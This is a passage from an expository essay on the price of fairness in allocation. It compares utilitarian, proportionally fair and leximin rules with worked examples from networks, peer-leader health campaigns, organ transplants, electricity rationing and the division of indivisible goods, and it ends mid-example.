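The two losses in each row of the table come from different feasible sets, so a planner wouldn't suffer both at once. With four people, a planner needs an α of about 0.6 or less to be sure of losing no more than 20 per cent of total utility. Bertsimas and colleagues read a value of about 1 off their graph for this case, but their formula allows a loss of 25 per cent at that value.

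Both losses grow with the number of people. With 100 people, the price of fairness can reach 64 per cent at α = ½, 81 per cent at α = 1 and 90 per cent at α = 2. The worst-off person can also do very badly. If 99 people each need a hundredth of a resource to reach a utility of 1 and the last person needs all of it, proportional fairness gives the last person a utility of 0.01, compared with 0.50 under leximin.

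### Without convexity

All these bounds depend on convexity. If the planner can't mix the earlier options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), leximin and the largest product both favour (0.1, 0.1). The total is then 0.2 instead of 1, a loss of 80 per cent. If the third option is (0.001, 0.001), both still favour it, and the loss is 99.8 per cent.

If the planner can toss a coin between the first two options, no total utility is lost. The argument that everyone can have at least 1/*n* of their maximum relies on averaging options, so it fails when the planner can't mix them.

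Bertsimas and colleagues mention mobile phone networks with severe interference as a practical case. Two phones might each send data quickly when the other is silent, but very slowly when both transmit at full power. If the phones can take turns, the set of achievable average rates is convex again.

### When a fairer rule gives a larger total

The worst-case bounds don't tell us which rule loses less total utility in a particular problem. If the feasible set is a polymatroid, for instance, every Pareto optimal allocation has the same total, so neither rule loses any. The bounds rise with α, but the loss in a given problem may not, as in the earlier choice between (5, 5, 20) and (4, 12, 12). *Is fair allocation always inefficient* (Tang, Wang and Low, 2004) shows that this can also happen in networks, even though the feasible set there is convex.

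Suppose four links in a row have capacities of 18, 6, 6 and 18. Mia uses the first two links, Lev the middle two and Noor the last two. Otto uses only the first link and Pia only the last.

| User | Proportional fairness | Leximin | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev | 2.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Mia and Noor, each | 3.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Otto and Pia, each | 14.4 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 38.4 | 39 | 42 |

Moving from proportional fairness to leximin raises Lev's rate and lowers Mia's and Noor's. Mia and Noor also share links with Otto and Pia, who can use the capacity this frees. For every unit Lev gains, Mia and Noor each lose one and Otto and Pia each gain one, so the total rises by one. The price of fairness is 8.6 per cent for proportional fairness and 7.1 per cent for leximin.

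This happens because the users who gain include the worst-off and the two best-off, while those who lose are in the middle. In the simpler line network, only the long-distance user gains from a higher α, and everyone else loses.

### Random preferences

In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) study how much total utility maximin loses in large random problems, rather than in the worst case. Each person's value for each indivisible good is drawn independently from the same distribution. The results hold for every maximin allocation, so they cover leximin too.

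When *N* people each get one of *N* goods, we can link each person to every good they value at or above some target. The planner can meet the target for everyone if each person can get a different good that they are linked to. If *N* is large and the values are random draws, this becomes possible once each person has about ln *N* links on average. The worst-off person therefore gets a good whose value is close to the level that only a fraction (ln *N*)/*N* of the draws exceed.

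For 1,000 people, that fraction is about 0.7 per cent. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-off person gets about 0.993. A utilitarian planner gives each good to whoever values it most, for an average value of 0.999 per good. The price of fairness is then less than 1 per cent, compared with a worst case above 99 per cent for a convex problem with 1,000 people.

Glazner and Leshem prove that the price tends to zero as the problem grows if the number of goods per person stays fixed and very high values are rare enough, as they are under the bell curve and the exponential distribution. The price also tends to zero if the number of people stays fixed while the number of goods grows, under a mild condition on the distribution. For example, if four people share 10,000 goods and each good goes to the person who values it most, everyone gets about 2,500 goods, so the utilitarian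 allocation is close to the best possible for the worst-off person.

However, the price can fall slowly as the number of people grows. If values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the worst-off of 1,000 people gets about 5.0 and the utilitarian average is 7.5, so the price is below about 34 per cent. For a million people, the bound is 22 per cent. The actual price may be lower, because most people get more than the minimum. The result for a fixed number of goods per person also doesn't cover distributions such as the Pareto, in which a few values are far larger than the rest.

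A more important limit is the assumption that everyone's values come from the same distribution. Under this assumption, people differ in which goods they like, but nobody is harder to satisfy than anyone else. In the worst cases for convex sets, some people, such as the long-distance users who take up capacity on every link, need far more of the resource than others to get the same benefit.

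## What happens when resources are scarce or a group is hard to reach?

Suppose the same three people, who get 10, 10 and 1 units of utility from each unit of a resource, can now each reach a utility of at most 1. If the resource is a nurse's time, a utility of 1 might mean a finished course of treatment. The first two people each need a tenth of a unit to reach the cap and the third needs a whole unit, so 1.2 units of the resource would be enough for everyone.

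| Supply | Utilitarian | Proportional fairness | Leximin | Loss under proportional fairness | Loss under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.07) | (0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | 30% | 75% |
| 0.6 | (1, 1, 0.4) | (1, 1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 37.5% |
| 1.2 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

With 0.2 units, a utilitarian planner can take the first two people to their caps. A leximin planner gives five-sixths of the supply to the third person, and everyone ends up with a sixth of what they need. With more than 0.2 units, the utilitarian planner gives the extra to the third person, so the two allocations move closer together. At 0.3 units, the proportionally fair planner agrees with the utilitarian one, because it gives each person a third of the supply, which takes the first two to their caps.

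Supply affects the losses only because of the caps. Without caps, doubling the supply doubles every feasible utility vector, so all three planners double their choices and the share of the total that they lose stays the same. For the same reason, cutting the supply from 0.2 units to 0.1 would not raise the losses above 30 and 75 per cent. At 0.2 units, the people the utilitarian planner favours have just reached their caps, and nobody else is near one.

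Fixed overheads have a similar effect. Suppose the clinic's staff must visit Birch every month and lose half a day travelling each time. With four days a month, a leximin planner treats about 26 patients in each town, and their combined number is 56 per cent below the utilitarian total of 120. With one day a month, the planner treats fewer than four in each town, 75 per cent below the utilitarian total for one day when combined. Without the travel time, the gap would be 50 per cent however many days the staff had.

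### Choosing people to pass on a message

Health and safety agencies often can't talk to everyone they want to reach, so they train a few people as *peer leaders* and rely on them to tell others. Computer scientists call the problem of choosing these people *influence maximisation*. In the usual model, the planner picks a fixed number of leaders from a network of friends. Everyone who hears the message gets one chance to pass it to each friend who hasn't heard it, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*. This continues until the message reaches nobody new. If *p* is a quarter, a leader with eight friends who haven't heard the message passes it to two of them on average.

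In the model, a person who has already heard the message gains nothing from hearing it again. Leaders with the same friends therefore waste some of their effort, and a planner with many leaders to choose eventually has to pick some who are less well connected.

Planners usually compare groups, not individuals, because some people have no friends in the network and only direct training can reach them. A group's utility is the expected share of its members who hear the message. Because this share is relative to the group's size, not to the most the planner could achieve for it, a group whose members hardly know anyone counts as badly off even if no choice of leaders could do much for it.

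*Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* warns that measures based on expected outreach can mislead because the spread is random. A campaign might have a 50% chance of reaching everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and a 50% chance of the reverse. Both groups would then have a utility of 0.5, although every campaign would leave one of them out completely.

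### How much the worst-off group can cost

Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019) apply maximin to groups in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, and prove that a planner can lose a share of the total arbitrarily close to 100 per cent by following it. In a version of their example, one popular person has 1,000 friends who don't know each other. Two more people, Quinn and Rosa, know only each other. Quinn is the only member of the first group, and everyone else is in the second. The planner can train one leader, and *p* is 10 per cent.

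Training the popular person reaches 101 people on average but never Quinn, so the first group has a utility of zero. Under maximin, the planner trains Rosa instead. Rosa, one of the second group's 1,002 members, then hears the message for certain, and Quinn hears it 10 per cent of the time. The average number of people reached falls by about 99 per cent, to 1.1, while the utility of the worst-off group rises from 0 to 0.001.

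Much of this loss arises because the planner must make a single indivisible choice. If the planner can draw lots, maximin means training Quinn about 9 per cent of the time and the popular person otherwise. Both groups then have an expected utility of about 0.09, and the loss falls to 9 per cent.

The rest comes from how the planner counts groups. Maximin over groups ignores their size, so a group of one counts as much as a group of a thousand. The product of the two groups' utilities ignores size too, and if the planner draws lots, the product is largest when Quinn is trained half the time. Rahmattalabi and colleagues avoid this by weighting each group by its size, which treats every member as having the group's average utility. The proportionally fair planner would then train Quinn about once in a thousand campaigns and lose only 0.1 per cent of the total.

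### Diversity constraints and equal shares

Tsang and colleagues offer a second standard, *diversity constraints*, because maximin can make a planner devote many leaders to a group that gains little from them. For each group, the planner works out how many members the group could reach without outside help if it had a share of the leaders proportional to its size. The final plan must reach at least that many members of each group. Subject to that, the planner maximises the total number of people reached.

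A badly connected group can demand little under this standard, since it would do badly on its own. The constraints can also protect a group that needs no protection. Rahmattalabi and colleagues give an example with 12 people and four leaders to train. Nine people form a group in which one central person is friends with the other eight, and the remaining three know nobody. If *p* is 0.9, training the central person and the three isolated people reaches an average of 8.2 people in the larger group and all three of the others. But the larger group's share is three leaders, which would let it reach 8.4 of its members on its own. The planner must therefore give it three leaders, which leaves one for the isolated people, and two of them never hear the message. The larger group gains 0.2 people on average, while the total falls from 11.2 to 9.4.

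Tsang and colleagues say that the loss under diversity constraints can also come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Their example doesn't show this. In it, the constraint rules out the best plan only if a central person passes the message to fewer than one friend on average, and the loss is then less than a third.

A stricter standard, *demographic parity*, requires every group to have the same utility. It can force a planner to reach fewer people without helping anyone. Suppose two groups have 102 members each and *p* is one half. In the first group, one central person knows all the others. In the second, a central person knows 51 others and the remaining 50 know nobody. With two leaders, training both central people reaches 51.5 members of the first group and 26.5 of the second. The planner can make the groups equal by training an ordinary member of the first group instead of the central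 one, but that reaches only 26.5 people there. *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* (2023) shows that the loss in total reach from strict parity has no upper limit in theory. In its experiments, however, some of the plans with the fairest results reached about as many people in total as competing plans.

### Experiments with homeless young people and in Sitka

Tsang and colleagues tested maximin and diversity constraints on four real networks of homeless young people in a large American city, where earlier projects had used peer leaders for HIV prevention. Each network had 60 to 70 people, 15 of whom the planner trained as leaders. The standard method, which repeatedly adds the leader who would reach the most extra people, reached almost no one in the smallest groups by sexual orientation. Maximin and diversity constraints each reduced the total number of people reached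 by about 5 to 13 per cent, with maximin causing the larger reduction.

They also simulated networks of 500 people based on the Antelope Valley in California, with 25 leaders. When the groups were geographic regions, maximin lost at least about 29 per cent. For other groupings, such as age or gender, the loss was below 17 per cent. Men and women were so well mixed that the standard method reached both about equally without any fairness rule.

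Rahmattalabi and colleagues studied a larger case in Sitka, Alaska, where landslides are frequent and the aim was to spread advice on how to prepare for them. They identified 5,940 residents from voter lists and interviews, and divided them by age, politics and how long they stay in the town into 16 groups of 112 to 693 people. The planner could train between 2 and 10 per cent of the residents, or roughly 120 to 590 people.

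Maximin lost more than 40 per cent of the total in the worst case. Alpha-fairness allowed a range of compromises. At one end, the planner could keep the gap in utility between the best-off and worst-off groups to 4 percentage points by giving up 36 per cent of the total. At the other end, accepting a gap of 26 points reduced the total by only 5 per cent. The most extreme value tested in Sitka, which corresponds to α = 10, gave a gap close to the one under maximin. The losses fell as the number of leaders grew, as in the example with caps.

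Nobody recorded who knows whom in Sitka, so these figures come from simulated networks that are plausible but may not match the real town. The researchers interviewed 14 people about which groups mix and which keep to themselves, used the interviews to estimate a probability of friendship for every pair of groups, and generated random networks from those probabilities. With 16 groups, there is also a good chance that at least one is very hard to reach, and under maximin that group determines the whole plan.

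The same researchers had recorded friendships in six networks of 124 to 296 homeless young people each, and they simulated a suicide-prevention campaign on these networks. They grouped people by race and merged the smallest groups. The table shows averages over the six networks, with α in place of their parameter.

| Rule | Gap with 5 leaders (points) | Loss with 5 leaders | Gap with 30 leaders (points) | Loss with 30 leaders |
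|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 12.5 | 0 | 15.7 | 0 |
| α = ½ | 9.7 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.3% |
| α = 1 (proportional fairness) | 8.5 | 3.4% | 4.3 | 2.9% |
| α = 3 | 7.5 | 5.1% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| α = 6 | 4.8 | 6.9% | 2.4 | 3.9% |
| Maximin | 3.5 | 16.6% | 2.0 | 10.8% |
| Diversity constraints | 8.2 | 14.4% | 8.2 | 12.7% |

Setting α to 6 gave almost as small a gap as maximin, with less than half the loss. With 30 leaders, diversity constraints gave a larger gap and a larger loss than proportional fairness. Scarcity mattered most under maximin, whose loss fell by about a third as the number of leaders rose from 5 to 30, while the loss under proportional fairness hardly changed.

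Some of the difference between maximin and the alpha-fair rules may come from the algorithms used. Finding the best set of leaders exactly usually takes too much computation, so these experiments compare approximate solutions. For the alpha-fair score, simply adding one leader at a time is guaranteed to reach at least about 63 per cent of the best possible total. That guarantee doesn't hold for the lowest group utility, because a leader may do nothing to raise it until another leader is in place. Maximin therefore needs more complicated algorithms, which may miss plans that lose less total utility.

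### Small groups and badly connected groups

Rahmattalabi and colleagues also varied one feature of a simulated network at a time. In one experiment, three groups had 100 members each and the planner trained 30 people. Members of the first group had about six friends within their group, members of the second had about three, and the researchers raised the number for the third from zero to six. Everyone also had about one friend in the other groups.

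The losses and the gap were largest when the third group had no internal friendships. They fell as those friendships increased, until the third group was about as well connected as the second. They then rose again, because the second group was now the hardest to reach and the third had become another easy one. Differences in connectedness changed the loss by up to 25 per cent. Making one of two groups up to nine times as large as the other changed the loss by less than 4 per cent, though the gap grew.

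Tests on larger networks suggest the same. Rui, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose a faster algorithm for maximin in *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* and test it on seven real networks. Two of these link Facebook friends at universities, where about one person in ten is faculty and the rest are students. On these two networks, maximin reduced total reach by less than 2 per cent with 10, 30 or 50 leaders, because people had around 50 friends each and the message passed easily between the groups.

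The exceptions were an enzyme network and a protein network, which have fewer than eight links per member and a smallest group of 2 to 3 per cent. With 10 starting points, the loss was 14 per cent in the enzyme network and 22 per cent in the protein network. With 50, it was 11 and 15 per cent. Because these are not social networks, the results are better evidence of how maximin performs in a sparse network with a tiny group than of how it would perform in a real campaign. The loss also depended on the algorithm, and was 35 per cent for a simple method in the protein network with 10 starting points.

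*Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving groups equal resources from giving them equal results. In its smallest example, one group has three people who all know each other, while the other has two who know each other and a third who knows nobody. Each person trained as a leader adds one unit of benefit to themselves and to each person they know. With one leader per group, the first group gets an average benefit of 1 and the second at most 2/3. Also training the person who knows nobody makes the averages equal, but the second group then has two of the three leaders.

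They also tested networks with two groups of 500 people. Members of the first group had about 32 friends each, and members of the second had about 12. The planner trained 100 people as leaders, and each leader gained one unit and gave 0.3 to every friend. The averages below are calculated from the totals and gaps they report.

| Rule | Average benefit, well-connected group | Average benefit, other group | Loss of total benefit |
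|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2.43 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness | 1.53 | 0.60 | 19% |
| Equal share of leaders | 1.39 | 0.65 | 22% |
| Maximin | 0.86 | 0.84 | 35% |

Proportional fairness gives each group nearly the same number of leaders, just as it gives Ash and Birch the same number of clinic days. To equalise the results, a planner has to give the second group many more leaders, and each of them does much less good.

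In data from two real websites, the blog directory BlogCatalog and the photo site Flickr, maximin reduced the total benefit by 0.5 and 5 per cent respectively, and proportional fairness reduced it by less than 0.2 per cent. On Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users in the data, maximin between men and women reduced the total benefit by about 1 per cent when the planner trained 1 per cent of users as leaders. The choice of leaders within each group mattered far more. Picking them at random, in the same numbers from each gender, gave 12 per cent of the benefit of picking the best-connected people. However, the model assumes that someone with five trained friends gains five times as much as someone with one, which makes well-connected leaders look better than they would if people needed to hear the message only once.

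### When a fair rule widens the gap

Rahmattalabi and colleagues consider another principle, *utility gap reduction*. If two plans differ only in where the planner places one leader, the planner should prefer the one with the smaller gap, provided its total utility is at least as large. They prove that no rule in the alpha-fair family always satisfies this principle.

Their example has three groups of 100 people and four leaders. Everyone always passes the message on, so one leader reaches a whole circle of friends. The planner can place one leader in each of four circles: 80 people in the best-off group, 60 and 10 in the middle group, and 30 in the worst-off group. This gives the groups utilities of (0.3, 0.7, 0.8), with the worst-off first. If the planner instead moves the leader from the circle of 10 to a mixed circle of four people from the worst-off group and six from the best-off, the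 utilities become (0.34, 0.6, 0.86).

Both plans reach 180 people, but the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.52, so under the principle the planner should keep the first plan. The proportionally fair planner moves the leader, because the product of the utilities rises from 0.168 to 0.175. A planner with α = 2 also moves the leader, because the sum of 1/*u* falls from 6.01 to 5.77, and so does a planner with any other α above 0. Leximin favours the move too, because it raises the lowest utility. Only the utilitarian planner is indifferent.

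This happens because the mixed circle links two groups, so the planner can't reach the four people in the worst-off group without also reaching the six in the best-off group. The middle group loses so that both can gain. The data network with Lev, Mia and Noor had the same pattern, where raising the lowest rate also raised the highest ones.

If there are no friendships between groups, moving one leader raises the utility of one group and lowers that of another, leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose the groups are the same size, the total doesn't fall and the gap shrinks. The worse-off of the two groups must then end up at least as well off as the worse-off one was before. Otherwise the two would have moved apart, and the gap could not have shrunk. Every alpha-fair planner with α above 0 therefore prefers the move, so there is no conflict.

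Rahmattalabi and colleagues state this result for groups of any size, but their proof assumes that the groups stay in the same order of utility. The result can fail if that order changes. Suppose one group has 100 members and the other has 10, with no friendships between them. One plan reaches 45 people in the large group and 8 in the small one, and another reaches 51 and 2. Both plans reach 53 people, and the gap in utility between the groups is smaller under the second plan, at 0.31 instead of 0.35. But the lowest utility is also smaller, at 0.2 instead of 0.45, so a leximin planner prefers the first plan, and so does a proportionally fair planner who weights groups by size.

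It is hard to blame the planners for that. A gap depends only on the best-off and worst-off groups, and it can shrink even when a different group becomes the worst off and has less than the previous worst-off group did. The first example is less clear. Four more people in the worst-off group hear the message, but ten people in the middle group no longer do, and most of the gain goes to the group that already had the most.

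### Transplants

Organs for transplant are scarce. In 2021, 43,617 people joined the kidney waiting list in the United States and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants, according to Cao and colleagues. Some patients gain fewer years of life from an organ than others, which makes them the equivalent of a hard-to-reach group.

In *Analysis of Allocation Rules for Heart Transplantation*, Hasankhani (2020) simulated the American heart transplant system and found that the total benefit under proportional fairness was about midway between the totals under max-min fairness and the utilitarian rule. In *Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules*, Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years and show that, under certain assumptions, the proportionally fair policy gives the better hearts to the patients who can expect more of those years. This differs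 greatly from helping the worst-off first, and older or sicker patients might well object. The most efficient policy in Hasankhani's thesis goes further, moving priority from sicker and older patients to healthier and younger ones.

A fairer rule doesn't always lower the total benefit, and can even raise it, because real systems often fall short of the best possible total. Hasankhani also tested small changes to the existing rules, which gave priority to hospitals near the donor. Merging the three nearest zones into one would have prevented an average of 319 of the 3,738 deaths in the simulation of 2006 to 2014. Of the policies compared, this change also came closest to the fairest possible policy.

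The price of fairness, meaning the efficiency lost by allocating fairly, can also be low in kidney exchange. Cao and colleagues report that Dickerson and others had found this in the standard model, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

### Rationing electricity

In countries that can't generate enough electricity, the grid operator often cuts off whole areas in turn. *Fairly Wired* (2025) gives the example of Nigeria, which produces about 38,000 gigawatt-hours a year for some 217 million people. The United Kingdom produces about 324,000 for 68 million, around 27 times as much per person. The paper studies how to share supply among households using leximin, with each household's utility equal to the fraction of time it has power.

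Each household has a fixed demand, and anything less is useless to it, since a washing machine that needs one kilowatt won't run on half of one. Serving a large household can therefore mean cutting off several small ones. Suppose the supply is 4 kilowatts, one household needs all 4, and four others need 1 each. A utilitarian planner, who maximises the total hours of power across households, keeps the four small households on all the time. A leximin planner switches between them and the large one, so that everyone has power half the time, which cuts the total by 37.5 per cent. A proportionally fair planner gives the large household a fifth of the time and cuts the total by 15 per cent. With 5 kilowatts, the leximin planner can run one small household at a time alongside the large one, so everyone gets power 57 per cent of the time and the loss is 29 per cent. With 8 kilowatts, every household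 can have power all the time.

A household's position on the grid also matters. In an example from *Fairly Wired*, three households need 2 kilowatts each, and the supply is again 4. The first and third have lines to the power station, but the second gets its power through the first, so it can be on only when the first is on. The second and third can therefore never be on together. Leximin gives each of them half the time and leaves the first on throughout. The first household gets twice as much as the others, but cutting it off would not help either of them. This schedule also delivers the most electricity possible, so serving the hard-to-reach second household does not reduce the total in this case.

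Even finding a maximin schedule is difficult. Suppose the supply is exactly half the total demand. Every household can then have power half the time only if the operator can split the households into two sets with equal total demand, and no known method does this quickly for every list of demands. *Fairly Wired* shows that the problem is hard for this reason even when every household has its own line to the station. If the grid has no loops, the paper's algorithm finds schedules as close to leximin as the operator wants, but smaller permitted errors take longer to compute.

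## What changes when the goods cannot be split?

Suppose a single bicycle must go to one of two people who both want it. Whoever misses out gets nothing and envies the other. So no rule can guarantee proportionality or an *envy-free* allocation, in which nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. If the goods can be split, a market with equal budgets guarantees both.

Planners therefore need a weaker guarantee, but some are too weak. On the fair-division website Spliddit, each person divides 1,000 points among the goods according to how much they want each one. Until 2016, the site's last-resort guarantee was the *maximin share*, the most a person could be sure of if they sorted the goods into one bundle per person and then received the worst bundle. One user tested the site with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone, and wrote to ask why one person got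 three goods and the others got one each. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, explain that any three bundles made from five goods include one with at most one good. Everyone's maximin share was therefore 200 points, which both (3, 1, 1) and the more even (2, 2, 1) would satisfy.

### Envy up to one good

An allocation is *envy-free up to one good*, or *EF1*, if one person's envy of another would always end if we ignored some single good in the other's bundle. Giving the bicycle to one person is EF1 because without it there is nothing to envy. With five identical goods, (2, 2, 1) is EF1 but (3, 1, 1) is not, because the person with three would still have more than the others if we ignored one of their goods.

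EF1 is easy to achieve on its own. Suppose Sam and Tess take turns picking their favourite remaining good, and Sam goes first. Tess may envy Sam's first pick. But if we ignore that pick, Tess picks before Sam in every round, so Tess likes each good Tess picks at least as much as the one Sam picks next.

However, taking turns can be wasteful. Suppose their values are as follows.

| | Desk | Lamp | Rug | Clock |
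|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tess | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Taking turns, Sam picks the desk, Tess the lamp, Sam the rug and Tess the clock, which gives Sam a value of 7 and Tess a value of 5. If Sam then traded the desk for the lamp and the clock, Sam's value would rise to 9 and Tess's to 10. Taking turns cannot produce this allocation because it gives each person two goods.

Combining EF1 with Pareto optimality is much harder. Caragiannis and colleagues show that an allocation that maximizes total utility or the minimum utility may not be EF1. Choosing the best EF1 allocation by either standard doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, because some other allocation may be better for someone and worse for nobody.

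### Why the largest product works

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any allocation with the largest product of utilities is both EF1 and Pareto optimal if values are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. Pareto optimality is easy to show when everyone's utility is positive, because raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's would increase the product.

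For EF1, suppose Sam would still envy Tess no matter which one of Tess's goods we left out. Let *S* be Sam's value for Sam's own bundle, *T* Tess's value for Tess's own bundle, and *E* Sam's value for Tess's bundle. Among the goods in Tess's bundle that Sam values, take the one with the smallest ratio of Tess's value to Sam's. Tess values it at *t* and Sam at *s*.

1. This good has the lowest ratio of Tess's value to Sam's, so its ratio is no higher than the ratio for the whole bundle: *t*/*s* ≤ *T*/*E*.
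2. Sam would envy Tess even without this good, so *S* + *s* < *E*.
3. Multiplying the two gives (*t*/*s*)(*S* + *s*) < *T*, which rearranges to (*S* + *s*)(*T* − *t*) > *ST*.

Moving the good to Sam would therefore raise the product, so the product wasn't the largest possible. If someone has to get nothing, the theorem still holds as long as the planner first gives something to as many people as possible.

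The same allocation also gives each of *n* people at least 2/(1 + √(4*n* − 3)) of their maximin share, which is 62 per cent for two people and 50 per cent for three. In 1,281 real divisions on Spliddit, it gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95 per cent of the time, and nobody got less than three-quarters of theirs. Spliddit adopted the rule in May 2016.

The result depends on additive values. Caragiannis and colleagues found cases with non-additive values where no allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. They left the question open for *submodular* values, where a good never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one within it. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) settles it with a two-person counterexample in which each good covers certain items and a bundle is worth the total value of the items it covers.

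### Eleven identical goods

Suppose Sam and Tess share eleven identical goods, and each good is worth 1 to Sam and 10 to Tess.

| Rule | Goods (Sam, Tess) | Utilities | Goods to leave out before the envy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (0, 11) | (0, 110) | 11 |
| α = ½ | (1, 10) | (1, 100) | 9 |
| Largest product | (5, 6) | (5, 60) | 1 |
| α = 2 | (8, 3) | (8, 30) | 5 |
| Leximin | (10, 1) | (10, 10) | 9 |

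Under leximin, Tess would still envy Sam if we left out eight of Sam's goods, because the other two would be worth 20 to her and her own share is worth only 10. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024) give a more extreme example in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, with ten goods that one person values at 1 each and the other values at a billion each. Leximin gives the first person nine of them.

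A leximin planner can defend this. If the goods are doses of a drug and Sam needs ten to get the benefit that Tess gets from one, then (10, 1) leaves them equally well off. But EF1 depends only on how each person values the two bundles, not on how Sam's benefit compares with Tess's. Anyone who thinks such comparisons should matter has a reason to reject EF1, and to give less weight to the fact that the allocation with the largest product satisfies it.

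### The only welfare function that guarantees it

Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, considered rules that apply the same increasing function *f* to each person's utility and maximize the sum. He proved that only the logarithm guarantees EF1. Maximizing the sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of utilities.

Suppose there are three goods, worth 0, 10 and 10 to Sam and 0.9, 1 and 1 to Tess. Any such rule gives the first good to Tess, since Sam doesn't value it. EF1 then requires the planner to give each of them one of the other two. If Sam got both, Tess would have 0.9 and would envy him even if we ignored one of his goods. If Tess got both, Sam would have nothing and would envy her in the same way. But a planner who maximizes the sum of the square roots of their values gives both to Sam, because the sum is then 5.42,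 compared with 4.54 if each gets one.

Avoiding this for all possible values requires that going from one good to two add the same amount to the score whether each good is worth 1 or 10. Suksompong uses 2*k* + 1 goods to show the same for going from *k* goods to *k* + 1. The logarithm meets this condition because the increase is always ln((*k* + 1)/*k*), and no other function does, apart from the logarithm rescaled or shifted by a constant.

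*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) drops the assumption that the score is a sum. It allows any function of the utilities that is continuous and strictly increasing when everyone has something. If maximizing the function guarantees EF1, the function must depend only on the product of the utilities, and any allocation that leaves someone with nothing must score lower than any that doesn't. The proof shows that raising one person's utility by the factor (*k* + 1)/*k* and lowering another's by the same factor never changes the score. Combining such steps proves the same for every ratio of whole numbers, and continuity extends the result to all other ratios.

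These results left open whether another rule could guarantee something slightly weaker, such as envy-freeness up to five goods. In October 2026, *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* showed that, for any fixed *k*, choosing the largest product is the only rule of this kind that guarantees envy-freeness up to *k* goods, even if all the goods are identical. The same holds for *proportionality up to k goods*, a weaker guarantee that each of *n* people would have at least 1/*n* of the total value if they got *k* more goods.

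The proof uses a very large number of identical goods. Suppose *n* people share *nL* of them, and person *i* values each at *x*ᵢ/*L*. Proportionality up to *k* goods requires everyone to get at least *L* − *k*. As *L* grows, *k* becomes negligible, so the planner must choose something close to an equal split, which gives person *i* a utility of *x*ᵢ. Every other split was available too. So (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) must score at least as high as any positive vector *y* with

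Σᵢ *y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ = *n*.

This is the condition for proportional fairness, with equality. Raising one person's utility by 1 per cent and lowering another's by 1 per cent keeps the sum at *n*, so the score can't rise. Repeating this in ever smaller steps multiplies one utility by any chosen number and divides the other by the same number, without raising the score. The same steps in reverse show that the score can't fall, so it depends only on the product of the utilities.

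With 1,100 goods instead of eleven, leximin gives Sam 1,000 and Tess 100, and Tess stops envying Sam only when we leave out 900 of Sam's goods. However many goods we agree to leave out, some larger total would require more.

The theorem covers only rules that maximise a function of people's utilities. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) gives a procedure that always produces an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation without maximising the product of utilities.

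### Whole numbers and normalised values

The proofs also rely on values such as 0.9 or *x*ᵢ/*L*, which Spliddit's users can't enter because points come in whole numbers. With whole-number values, other rules can guarantee EF1. One rule scores each person's utility *u* as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*u* and maximises the total across people, which is called *harmonic welfare*.

It is easy to see why this works when each person values all the goods equally. Whatever whole number a good is worth to someone, going from *k* goods to *k* + 1 adds at least 1/(*k* + 1) to their score, and going from *k* + 1 to *k* + 2 adds less than 1/(*k* + 1). The planner therefore never lets anyone get two goods ahead of someone else. In the example above, harmonic welfare also gives Sam five goods and Tess six.

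Harmonic welfare can also avoid the loss in total value that can come from choosing the largest product. In the earlier example with ten people, giving everyone something cut the total from 83 to 19. Celine and colleagues note that harmonic welfare chooses the allocation with a total of 83, which is still EF1 even though one person gets nothing. They haven't found the exact condition a function must meet to guarantee EF1 for all whole-number values.

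Another approach is to normalise each person's values so that all the goods together are worth 1 to them. Each good is then worth 1/11 to both Sam and Tess, so leximin gives one of them five goods and the other six. Celine and colleagues show that when each person's goods are identical and everyone's values are normalised, any strictly concave function guarantees EF1. They conclude that the largest product is special because it doesn't depend on the units used for each person's values.

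Eckart and colleagues study the whole alpha family with normalised values. For two people, every α of 1 or more gives an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation. Let *S* and *T* be Sam's and Tess's normalised utilities. If *S* + *T* were less than 1, swapping bundles would give Sam 1 − *S*, which is more than *T*, and Tess 1 − *T*, which is more than *S*. The planner would prefer the swap, so *S* + *T* must be at least 1. If Sam still envied Tess after any one good was removed from her bundle, the planner could move the same good as in the earlier proof. This would raise the product of their utilities and leave both people with more than *S*, the lower of the two original utilities. Every rule with α of 1 or more ranks such a change as an improvement.

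With three people, this no longer works. Suppose a third person, Vic, wants only a piano. Sam, Tess and Vic each have 110 points.

| | Piano | Each of the eleven other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | 99 | 1 |
| Tess | 0 | 10 |
| Vic | 110 | 0 |

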